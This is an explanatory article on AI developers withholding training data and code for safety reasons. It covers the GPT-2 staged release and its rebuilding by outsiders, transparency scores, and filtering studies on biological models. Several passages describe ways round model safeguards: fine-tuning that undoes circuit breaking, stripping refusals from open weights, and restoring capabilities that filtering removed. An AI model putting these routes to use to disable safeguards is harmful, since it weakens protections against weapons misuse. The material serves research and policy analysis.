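# Withholding Training Data and Code for Safety Reasons: What Is Held Back and Whether the Claims Can Be Checked

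## What a model release contains and what can be held back

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly until the model does some task well, such as predicting how a text continues. The examples it learns from are its training data. Its training code is the programs and settings that turn those examples into a model, including the programs that filter the examples. Many developers publish a model's weights, or only its test results, and withhold the data and code. Some give safety as a reason, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, because someone might use the material to cause harm. No single written rule governs the practice, and safety is seldom the only reason, since the same data and code may also have commercial value or carry legal risk.

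### The parts of a release

On 3 September 2026, the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi released a family of six language models along with most of what went into making them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report by the institute's K2 Team, lists the final weights, 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), logs of the training runs, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 collections of code. The institute's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that researchers could use these materials to retrace the models' development and reproduce the results, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*.

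Materials that a developer has announced may not be available yet. A day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026) noted in *K2 Horizon* that the promised training data were still missing. The later technical report lists five datasets with their sizes, but all of them are for pre-training, the first and longest stage. For the later stages, the team published the programs that produced the data and says that readers can use them to regenerate it. If a program uses another language model to write examples, running it again will usually produce different text, so the reader gets a similar dataset rather than the one the team used.

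A full release of a language model has roughly the following parts.

| Part | With it, a reader can | Without it, a reader cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | run the model on their own machines, modify it and study its internals | do more than send questions to the developer's service, if there is one |
| Training data | search for a given document and measure which topics the data cover | confirm what the developer included or left out |
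| Data-filtering code | see which rule removed a document and count the rule's mistakes | tell what "filtered" meant in practice |
| Training code | repeat the training, given enough computing power, and look for errors in it | repeat it except by writing new code from a description |
| Settings, such as the share of each data source | run the training code as the developer ran it | know whether a different result comes from a wrong guess at a setting |
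| Code for running the model | load the weights and get answers | use the weights without first rebuilding the model's design |
| Evaluation sets (test questions and answer keys) | repeat the test, and look for its questions in the training data | recompute the score |
| Prompts (the instructions around each question) | put the question to the model in the same words | tell a difference in the model from a difference in wording |
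| Outputs (the model's recorded answers) | grade the answers again without running the model | check how the developer graded the original answers |

Developers publish these parts in many combinations. *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its developers published the weights, the code for running and adapting the model, and 816 rows of individual test results. They did not publish the training program, the generators that produced the artificial training data, or the generators' settings. Readers need the generator to recreate artificial data, so keeping it private withholds both data and code.

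A release can also include training recipes without the weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of language-model designs, provides public recipes and test outputs for 48 of its training runs but no weights for them, because only 16 other sets of weights were cleared for release. Anyone who wants those 48 models has to train them again.

A published part may also be of little use to the person who downloads it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, where a developer makes a part available, from access, where people can actually use it. The paper estimates that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on its longest inputs takes 12 Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each. Similarly, outsiders mostly cannot run code that depends on one company's internal libraries.

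### Training, fine-tuning and filtering

A modern model's training data consists of several datasets, with at least one for each stage of training. In pre-training, the K2 Team's largest model learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Mid-training continued this next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Post-training then improved particular skills. The model attempted tasks, a program scored the results, and the training strengthened whatever had led to success. A last round of training used worked demonstrations.

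That last round is an example of fine-tuning, which is further training of existing weights on a smaller dataset. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do it, for good or bad purposes. A developer's statement about one training stage doesn't cover the others. For example, a developer who removed dangerous text from the pre-training data may have said nothing about the fine-tuning data.

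Filtering means removing documents before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for biology texts with both legitimate and harmful uses. The filter first checks every document against a list of keywords, and most pass without further review. Documents with several listed terms go to a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted material. Those that score above a set threshold are removed. The keyword list, the classifier and the threshold together determine what counts as "hazardous" in that dataset. A lower threshold would remove more harmless biology and a higher one would let more hazardous material through, so someone who knows only that a filter existed knows very little about it.

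### From an interface to a fully open model

Meta's Muse Spark shows the difference between a model offered through an interface and an open-weight model, which is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public. At first the public could use Muse Spark only through Meta's website and app, while selected users also had a private programming interface, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. This arrangement lets the developer watch what people ask, change the model and cut off a user. In October 2026 Meta released an open-weight version, as The Standard's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported. A developer cannot recall copies of the weights once people have downloaded them.

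Developers often release a model's weights with little else. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) notes that such releases often lack the exact data mixture, the filtering programs, the order of training examples, the logs, and the sources the developer considered and rejected.

A fully open model comes with its data and code as well. The Swiss project Apertus is one of the few large examples. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) says that weights, data, code, recipes and values must all be open, where "values" means a published charter for the model's behaviour. Even so, anyone who downloads the final models must first agree to an acceptable-use policy. "Fully open" here refers to how much the project published, so a fully open model can still come with conditions.

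Few well-known models are released with their training data and code. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the documentation of 41 model releases. None of the 27 open-weight entries met their criteria for access to training code or for data that others could replicate, while all 14 open-source entries did. Part of that gap arises because they used the availability of code and data to assign models to the two groups. They also relied on documents and did not try to reproduce anything. But other counts also suggest that such releases are rare. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found open training data for two of the 50 best models on one coding test, and both were variants of the same model. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases and found a complete data recipe in none of them, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure*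 (2026).

### What the Open Source AI Definition asks for

Mozilla took its standard for a complete recipe from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition of open-source software. In 2024 the OSI published version 1.0 of a definition for AI. A system qualifies if its developer releases the parameters (the weights and similar values), the complete code for training and running it, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The definition does not require the developer to release all the training data.

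How much a developer must share depends on the kind of data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* distinguish four classes:

- The developer must share open data, which anyone may copy and pass on.
- For public data, which others can inspect for as long as they stay online, the developer must state where to find them.
- The same duty applies to data that others can obtain from a third party, including for a fee.
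- Unshareable nonpublic data, such as personal medical records, may stay private, but the developer must describe in detail what they are and how the developer collected them. A hospital could then assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

Some people objected during the drafting that anything short of full access to the data undermines reproducibility and security. The initiative replied that requiring full access would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, because laws that permit training on data often forbid sharing it. Its volunteers had also concluded that the code for training and data processing matters more than the data for modifying a system. When they tested the definition on existing models, Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit research groups, passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not.

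The initiative's reasons for keeping data private are privacy, copyright, the protection of Indigenous knowledge and uncertainty about the law in other countries. Danger is not on the list, and the initiative calls the responsible development of AI a separate conversation. A developer could argue that danger is one of the "explainable reasons" that the fourth class allows, but this is doubtful because the Open Source Initiative's *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition* asks for "all legally shareable data", and a dangerous dataset can be legal to share. The definition has no similar exception for code, so a developer who withholds filtering code for safety reasons does not meet it.

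### Five claims that accompany withholding

A developer who holds something back for safety usually makes several claims at once, and they need different evidence.

A hazard claim is a claim that publishing a dataset or piece of code would add to harm. For example, a developer might write that releasing its virology data would help people who want to make a weapon. To support the claim, the developer has to compare what people could do with the material with what they can already do without it. The difference is the marginal risk. Xu and colleagues made such a comparison before releasing Apertus 1.5, but for model weights rather than data. They removed the models' tendency to refuse, asked for weapon recipes, and found nothing in the answers beyond what is already on the web. They excluded making biological weapons from the test, reasoning that it needs specialised equipment, so their finding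 does not cover a virology dataset.

A content claim is about what the training data contain or leave out, such as "We filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training data." The best evidence is the data themselves. Without the data, an outsider would want the filter, samples of what it removed and kept, and its error rates. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had publicly mentioned such filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed, or how they judged the result.

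"We trained this model from scratch on the dataset described here" is a process claim, meaning that it ties the model to stated data and a stated procedure. Logs, checkpoints and a repeat of the training can all provide evidence about it. The release that accompanies *Numbat* (2026), an account of a self-built machine-learning system, shows how easily a check of the model's scores can take the place of that evidence. Anyone can load the published weights into standard software and recompute the reported scores. The developers also state that training began from random numbers and used no pretrained weights. That may well be true, but recomputing the scores does not test it, because a model fine-tuned from someone else's weights could score just as well.

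Outsiders can most easily check behaviour claims, which are about what the finished model does or cannot do, such as "The model gives no useful help with building a weapon." They need only the model, or an interface to it, and enough skill and patience to test it thoroughly. Until they have done so, the claim rests on the developer's own tests. For example, Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* reported Meta's statement that the open-weight Muse Spark had received extra safety training and had passed the company's release criteria.

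The motive claim is the hardest to settle. When a company says it is keeping its training code private to protect the public and not its market position, the direct evidence is in internal records. Outsiders mostly have to judge by conduct, such as whether the company also withholds things that could hurt nobody. Developers do not always claim that safety is their only motive. Meta's Alexandr Wang gave both security and performance as reasons for generally keeping the company's most advanced technology closed, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. A bad motive would not refute the hazard claim, since a company that cares only about its rivals may still hold dangerous data.

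Confirming the claim that outsiders can test does not confirm the others. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They then applied circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, to the unfiltered model. On ordinary tests of the targeted biology, the filtered models and the circuit-broken one performed comparably, each type doing slightly better on one format of question. A tester who sees a low score therefore cannot tell whether the developer removed the documents or suppressed what the model had learned from them.

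Someone with the weights can test a model further by fine-tuning it. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more knowledge than before. This is real but indirect evidence about what the training data contained. It covers only the topics the testers thought to ask about, and it cannot identify which documents were in the data. A true claim about the data's content also doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. The filtered models answered the biology questions well once the testers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt.

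A developer may report truthfully that its filter removed all the dangerous biology and that the model fails every test on the subject. Neither claim shows that release would be dangerous. The first, if anything, weakens the case for withholding the filtered dataset on that ground, since the dangerous documents are no longer in it. The removed documents might be dangerous to release, but if they came from public web pages, the developer would still have to show that collecting them in one place makes harm easier. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, data and filtering code, but the biology texts from which they drew their keywords are available only to people who apply for access.

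## What developers have withheld and the reasons they gave

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-documented case of a developer withholding a language model, its data and its code for safety reasons. Outsiders rebuilt the model while OpenAI was still deciding what to publish, so the case offers some evidence of how much the withholding achieved.

### GPT-2: the announcement and the staged release

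OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence with several coherent paragraphs. The company wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019): "We are not releasing the dataset, training code, or GPT‑2 model weights." It did publish a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model, and the code for generating text with it.

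OpenAI's stated reason was that people could use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social-media posts, and spam and phishing. These are all uses of a finished model. OpenAI did not separately argue in the announcement that the dataset itself would be dangerous. Presumably it kept back the data and training code because someone with both, and enough computing power, could train the withheld model themselves.

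OpenAI called the decision an experiment and did not claim to be sure it was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to gain time for a discussion about publishing such systems. It promised to return to the subject in six months.

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted a "staged release" of GPT-2, publishing progressively larger versions and looking for harm between releases. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model in November. Meanwhile, research groups at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied misuse,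 detection and bias under agreements with the company.

The staged release covered the weights. OpenAI never published most of the training data or the training code.

| Part of GPT-2 | February 2019 | By the final release in November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | smallest version only | all four versions |
| Code for running the model | published | published |
| Training code | withheld | still withheld |
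| Training data (WebText) | withheld | a sample of about 260,000 documents and a list of the 1,000 largest sources |
| Rules for cleaning the data | a brief description | little more |
| Outputs | selected examples | about 250,000 samples for each model and setting |

### Rebuilding the withheld model

In August 2019, while the largest version of GPT-2 was still private, a group at Brown University released its own version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience of language modelling could replicate many of OpenAI's results. The group adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and valued the cloud computing at about $50,000.

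The students had to guess at some of the dataset, because OpenAI had explained that WebText consisted of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points but had given few details of the cleaning. They collected such links from a public archive of Reddit, then removed Wikipedia, text in other languages, near-duplicates and very short pages. They tried several times to reach OpenAI's team with questions, without success. Their model still predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the test datasets, and they also published their version of the data.

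Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2. He planned to publish his version but decided against it after talking with researchers. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a first-hand account of rebuilding the model, describes problems with Google's documentation and error messages, which are ordinary engineering troubles that OpenAI's secrecy did not cause.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, predicted much of this a day after the announcement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), he estimated that the computing needed to replicate GPT-2 would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error, and that the work would take at least a couple of months. He argued that at that price, withholding would shut out small organisations but not the threat that worried him most,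 a foreign state running a disinformation campaign.

### What the absence of misuse shows

OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues reported some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who understood little about machine learning. They attributed the talk to the press coverage in February, and it had declined by mid-May. They saw no one exchanging malicious code and no large-scale misuse. OpenAI wrote when it released the full model in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

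One partner, the Middlebury group, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist text, including white supremacist and jihadist writing, and obtained models that produced propaganda in each style. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. The argument for release came largely from comparing the full model with the smaller version already public. In a Cornell survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the smaller version's. By November, other developers had also released larger language models, so releasing GPT-2 in full added much less risk than it might have in February.

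The monitoring does not establish that the original hazard claim was wrong. For most of the nine months the full model was not available to the public, so the monitoring mainly covered what people did with smaller versions, and it covered the people who were easiest to watch. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that governments and sophisticated criminals might be working on such tools unseen, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. A lack of activity on forums is therefore weak evidence about the foreign state Howard described. The record also doesn't show whether misuse was rare because OpenAI withheld the model or because its text was not yet reliable enough to be worth using.

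If two students could rebuild the model for $50,000, withholding it could delay its spread by months at most. OpenAI acknowledged that motivated people could replicate the results whether or not it released them. The delay may still have been useful. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

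### Critics and defenders

Two weeks after the announcement, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected mainly to how OpenAI had made its case. OpenAI had published a list of general risks without a rigorous assessment to support it, and had shown the full model to a few journalists but not to academics, who could have studied those risks. It had also compared its decision to "responsible disclosure", in which security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. EFF replied that nobody could patch society against convincing text, and that OpenAI had set no date for full publication. EFF also feared that other private laboratories, which already had commercial reasons to withhold data and code, would take the decision as permission to do so.

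Other critics called the announcement a publicity stunt. OpenAI's later actions weaken that charge, at least for the weights, since it reported back after six months as promised and later published the full model. By then opinion was more mixed. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because the best detectors of machine-written text were models of the same kind. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release did little good for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body to which OpenAI belongs, called it "a useful experiment".

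The people who made the decision have since disagreed about its lessons. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a retrospective by Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019. Clark thought that predictions of harm from AI may well come true, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting its timing, scale and severity. Willison noted that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for around $20.

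OpenAI moved further from its earlier position in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which describes GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" and connects it with an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in a single leap. Miles Brundage, who helped decide on the release and later led policy research at the company, rejected this account, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He wrote that none of the caution had rested on that belief, and that releasing the model in steps while sharing the lessons was exactly what OpenAI now recommends. He was troubled by the burden of proof, because he thought a developer that may hold something back only with overwhelming evidence of imminent danger will go on releasing until the harm has happened.

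The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts that the decision was a mistake but warns against learning only that caution looks silly. The useful lesson depends on why it was a mistake. Judging by the record from 2019, OpenAI most likely overestimated how soon this kind of text generator would be useful to abusers, and that error about one model provides very little evidence about the next.

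### Later cases

Unlike with GPT-2, OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 from its introduction in March 2023 and withheld information about how it had made the model. The technical report gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. As reasons, it cites both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models, without specifying which reason applies to which item. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in an interview that month that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. He also described training data as a form of technology that the company kept to itself, much as it did the model's size.

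Developers of image and speech generators mostly withheld the model and its code because of what users might make with them. In May 2022, Google described Imagen, which turns a written description into a picture, but declined to release code or a public demonstration. It cited possible misuse and also the training data, part of which came from an uncurated collection of web images that contained pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google thought the model had absorbed some of this. The following year, Google was offering a version to business customers of its cloud service.

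In June 2023, Meta described Voicebox, a speech generator that could imitate a voice from a two-second recording, but withheld the model and code because of the risk of misuse. The training data were audiobooks, mostly out of copyright and not dangerous in themselves. A year later, Microsoft described VALL-E 2, which needs three seconds of a person's speech. Clark noted in *Import AI 377* that Microsoft was not releasing the system, at least for the time being.

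A staged release can also fail for practical reasons. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers, intending to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the first stage began, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

In May 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published a paper in *Nature* describing AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. They supplied a written outline of the algorithm instead of working code. Scientists could submit a limited number of queries a day through a website, which did not accept most new drug-like molecules. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter of protest because *Nature* normally expects authors to share the code a paper depends on.

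The authors and the journal gave somewhat different reasons. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, told *Nature*'s news team that the company had to balance wide access against Isomorphic's ability to discover drugs commercially. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief said biosecurity was one factor the journal weighs when it allows an exception. In an editorial, the journal added that private companies do much of the world's research and that it wanted more of them to publish. DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and did so in November 2024. Anyone can now download the code to run the model for non-commercial use, and academics can apply for the weights, but DeepMind did not include the training code in the release. By then, other groups had built similar models from the published description, as the Brown students had done with GPT-2.

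### What conferences and journals ask

Publishing rules in AI research give authors a good deal of room to withhold data and code. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, requires a checklist with every paper. On it, authors state whether they provide open access to the data and code, with instructions good enough to reproduce the main results. They may answer "no", and reviewers may not reject a paper merely because the code is missing, unless the code is central to the contribution. The checklist also covers any safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators or datasets scraped from the web.

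The checklist's question about safeguards applies to material that authors release. Authors who withhold their data can answer "No" to the question about openness and give a short justification, which may be commercial. They do not have to claim a hazard, or to support the claim if they make one. The checklist therefore provides little evidence of how often danger is the real reason for withholding data.

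*Nature* requires authors to make data and code available to readers and to tell the editors about any restrictions when they submit a paper. The editors decide whether to accept those restrictions. They did so for AlphaFold 3, but readers learned why only after the protest. *Science* has tried a compromise with a Microsoft study of protein design, whose sensitive parts are available to vetted applicants.

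In each of these arrangements, the developer or a journal editor makes the decision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed giving part of it to a neutral "staged release board", which would choose the outsiders who get early access to a model, so that auditors would have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering finding. OpenAI's GPT-2 partnerships lacked this protection because OpenAI chose the partners and negotiated the terms with each.

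### How common data secrecy is

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest recent count of what developers withhold. It scores companies that make foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four of these cover the resources that went into the model, including data, computing power and code. Two people scored each company independently and agreed on 89 per cent of the decisions, and the companies could then contest the results.

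The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that fall has causes other than greater secrecy. The researchers replaced or changed most of the indicators, leaving 55 new and only nine unchanged, and deliberately made several harder to satisfy. They also scored a different group of companies, including xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, all of which scored low. Only seven of the 23 companies they approached submitted a report, compared with 14 of 19 the year before, and the researchers had to rely on public documents for six others.

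There are also some signs of a real decline in transparency. Seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost points, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29. A few companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, a change that does not depend on how the indicators were written. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs reported the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

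Training data was among the most secret subjects in all three editions. In 2025, companies earned on average 31 per cent of the points for explaining how they acquired their data and 15 per cent for describing its properties. Five indicators cover those properties: the data's size, its mix of languages and subjects (one indicator each), whether any outsider has access to it, and whether the description would let someone rebuild it. Eight of the 13 companies satisfied none of the five.

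IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's history, and earned every available point for data, computing power and code. It was the only one of the 13 companies to release code that others could use to train and run its model. A commercial developer can evidently disclose this much and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, and it estimated the total cost of its model at $10 million, far below what the largest models cost. Its example is weaker evidence about a developer whose model might be dangerous, or whose rivals would gain more from the disclosures.

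### Telling safety from other motives

Companies have several reasons for keeping data secret that are unrelated to public safety. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, which make it risky to say where the data came from. Anthropic settled one of these suits, over books, for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues also suggest that companies see their computing resources as a competitive advantage, and that publishing findings about a model's risks could invite legal claims. A dataset can also be embarrassing, as Google's description of the images used to train Imagen suggests.

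One way to separate these motives from safety is to look at information that is unlikely to hurt anyone if published, such as the share of French in a dataset or the price a company paid a newspaper for its archive. If a developer withholds harmless details along with hazardous ones, safety cannot be its only reason. Most of the companies in the index disclose neither the language shares nor the prices, and only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

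A developer might answer that such details still help rivals catch up, and that a faster race between companies is itself unsafe. Sutskever's remarks show how close this argument is to the commercial one. A developer who makes it may be sincere, and may even be right. But the argument would justify withholding anything that makes a model better, so outsiders cannot tell it apart from ordinary trade secrecy by looking at what a company withholds.

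OpenAI kept GPT-2's training code and its dataset, WebText, private after its stated reason for doing so had lapsed. From November 2019 anybody could download the full model, and a close copy of the dataset was also public, so withholding the code and data could no longer prevent the misuse that OpenAI had warned of in February 2019. OpenAI gave no new reason when it announced the final release. Copyright is a plausible one, because WebText consisted of other people's web pages, but that is an inference. The question of why data are withheld also arises with gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI published in 2025 without their training data. Once the weights are public, a developer who cites safety needs to explain why releasing the data would itself be dangerous.

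OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2's weights looks more like a safety decision. The company named the harms it feared, gave partners access to study those harms, set a date for a review, and released the model when the evidence seemed to allow it. A company with purely commercial motives could have done the same, but it would have had less reason to publish the weights.

A company can have a genuine security reason to withhold information about one subject and still be open about a related one. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding some information, yet both publish an account of how they protect their weights from theft. The researchers judged that a company can publish such an account with little or no harm to its security. OpenAI was also more open about some subjects than others, earning 80 per cent of the points for describing its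 model's safeguards, 8 per cent for how it acquired its data and none for the data's properties.

### Withholding a whole model

Outsiders can test a released model even if its developer keeps the training data private. Withholding the model as well prevents that testing, but it also prevents misuse for as long as nobody steals or rebuilds the model. Until November 2019, only OpenAI and those it chose could test the largest version of GPT-2. Anyone can test it now, but claims about what its training data, WebText, contained are still based on a sample, a list of sources and a reconstruction.

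Outsiders can at least try out a model's behaviour when the developer offers an interface without the weights, as Meta first did for Muse Spark. When a model is unreleased, they can see only what the developer chooses to show, such as the proofs OpenAI has published from a mathematics model.

A developer can also decline to build the next model. In a recent statement, OpenAI calls for "extreme caution", describes new dangers to computer security, and says it will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power. If OpenAI does hold back, there will be no weights, dataset or outputs to examine, so outsiders will have to judge from the company's spending, its hardware and its own account whether it stopped for safety or because the next model was not worth the money.

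## How publishing data or code could add to harm

OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 concerned what people might do with the finished model. A developer who withholds a dataset or training code for safety reasons needs a further argument, because most such material is of little use to an attacker until someone trains a model with it.

The strongest safety case for withholding starts with the fact that a developer can release a withheld file later but cannot take back a published one. Some kinds of misuse need only one capable group among everyone who downloads the file, and a defence may take years to build or may not exist. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) add in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that computing power and general-purpose code are now widely available, so for some dangerous uses of biology the right data may be the main thing an attacker lacks.

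Permanence alone would justify withholding everything, so a developer also has to explain how publishing this particular material would lead to harm.

### Routes from publication to harm

Some data would harm people if published, even if no one trained a model on it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) mentions images of child sexual abuse and instructions for illegal acts as material that developers filter out of training sets. Medical records and private messages are also clear examples. A developer can usually support this kind of hazard claim simply by saying what the material is. But the claim applies only to the harmful items, and a developer who can find them can remove them and publish the rest. It therefore justifies withholding a whole dataset only if those items are too numerous or too scattered to find.

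A dataset can also supply a capability that available models lack. Suppose an open-weight model handles biology well in general but does badly on one group of viruses because its developer left data on them out of the training set. Someone who obtains the missing data could fine-tune the model on it. Such a dataset can be a concern even if no single item in it would be dangerous in a human reader's hands, because a model can learn from all the items together.

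Training code can make a restricted model cheaper to rebuild. A paper usually only outlines the method, so an outsider has to fill the gaps by trial and error and pay for computing power with each attempt. Working code removes much of that expense, although the outsider still has to find the data and pay for the final training run. For example, the Brown University students who rebuilt GPT-2 started from the published code of Grover, a similar model.

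Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that each part of a release helps different people. Expert teams could work out the code from the paper, so publishing the code mostly helps people with less skill. Weights are most useful to those who could not afford the training. A new scientific idea helps experts who would not have thought of it themselves. In each case, the people who gain most are those who can use the material but could not produce it, a position Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

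Code can also show how the developer built a model's safeguards. A filtering program reveals which topics the developer removed, and therefore which ones someone might try to put back. A published detector gives an attacker something to practise against. Grover was designed both to write fake news articles and to recognise them. When its developers discarded the articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector first learned from many such examples. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason against making a detector freely available.

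Keeping safeguard code secret protects much less once the weights are public. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can switch off external filters, and that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. People have already shared thousands of language models altered in this way. An attacker who can do this has little need for the original safety-training code. The argument for secrecy is stronger when the model is available only through an interface, because attackers have to get past safeguards they cannot alter.

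### Evidence that training data affect dangerous capabilities

The best evidence that data can supply a missing capability comes from two biological models whose developers deliberately left some data out.

ESM3 is a model that can propose new proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. It learned from proteins' amino acid sequences, their shapes and descriptions of their functions. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, before releasing the weights of a small version, the company removed data related to viruses, and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. The filter removed 10.6 million sequences, well under 1 per cent of the 2.78 billion natural proteins that the model learned from.

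The developers also trained a version of the same size, with the same computing power, on unfiltered data. They compared the two on 217 sets of laboratory results, 28 of them for viral proteins. In these experiments, scientists had altered a protein at one position at a time and measured how well each altered version worked. The models had to predict the results. A score of 1 means a model ranked the altered proteins in exactly the same order as the measurements, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to them. A separate test, also scored from 0 to 1, measured how accurately the models predicted the shapes of viral proteins.

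| Test | Trained on unfiltered data | Trained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of changes to other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Shapes of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The filtered model predicted the effects of changes to viral proteins no better than a standard table of how readily one amino acid replaces another, which holds no information about any particular protein. Its predictions for other proteins were only slightly worse than the unfiltered model's. The two versions differed mainly in their data, so the filter probably caused the gap. Filtering had much less effect on predictions of protein shape, so removing data does not weaken every related ability equally.

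These results show that data affect capability, but not that the capability was dangerous. A score of 0.28 is low, and someone who wanted such predictions could already use an older statistical method, which did better on viral proteins than even the unfiltered version of ESM3.

Evo 2 is a model of DNA trained on 9.3 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of the genetic code. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. The model was poor at predicting the DNA of such viruses. On 18 sets of laboratory results for proteins from viruses that infect humans, its predictions did not correlate with the measurements, whereas on bacterial and human proteins it was competitive with leading specialised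 models. When the developers tried to make it produce proteins of dangerous human viruses, the results were effectively random.

The ESM3 comparison isolates the effect of the data better than the Evo 2 results do, because ESM3's developers compared two versions of one model. The Evo 2 results mainly compare one kind of protein with another, and viral proteins might also be harder to predict for other reasons. Brixi and colleagues warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that later training on the excluded kind of data restored some of Evo 2's performance.

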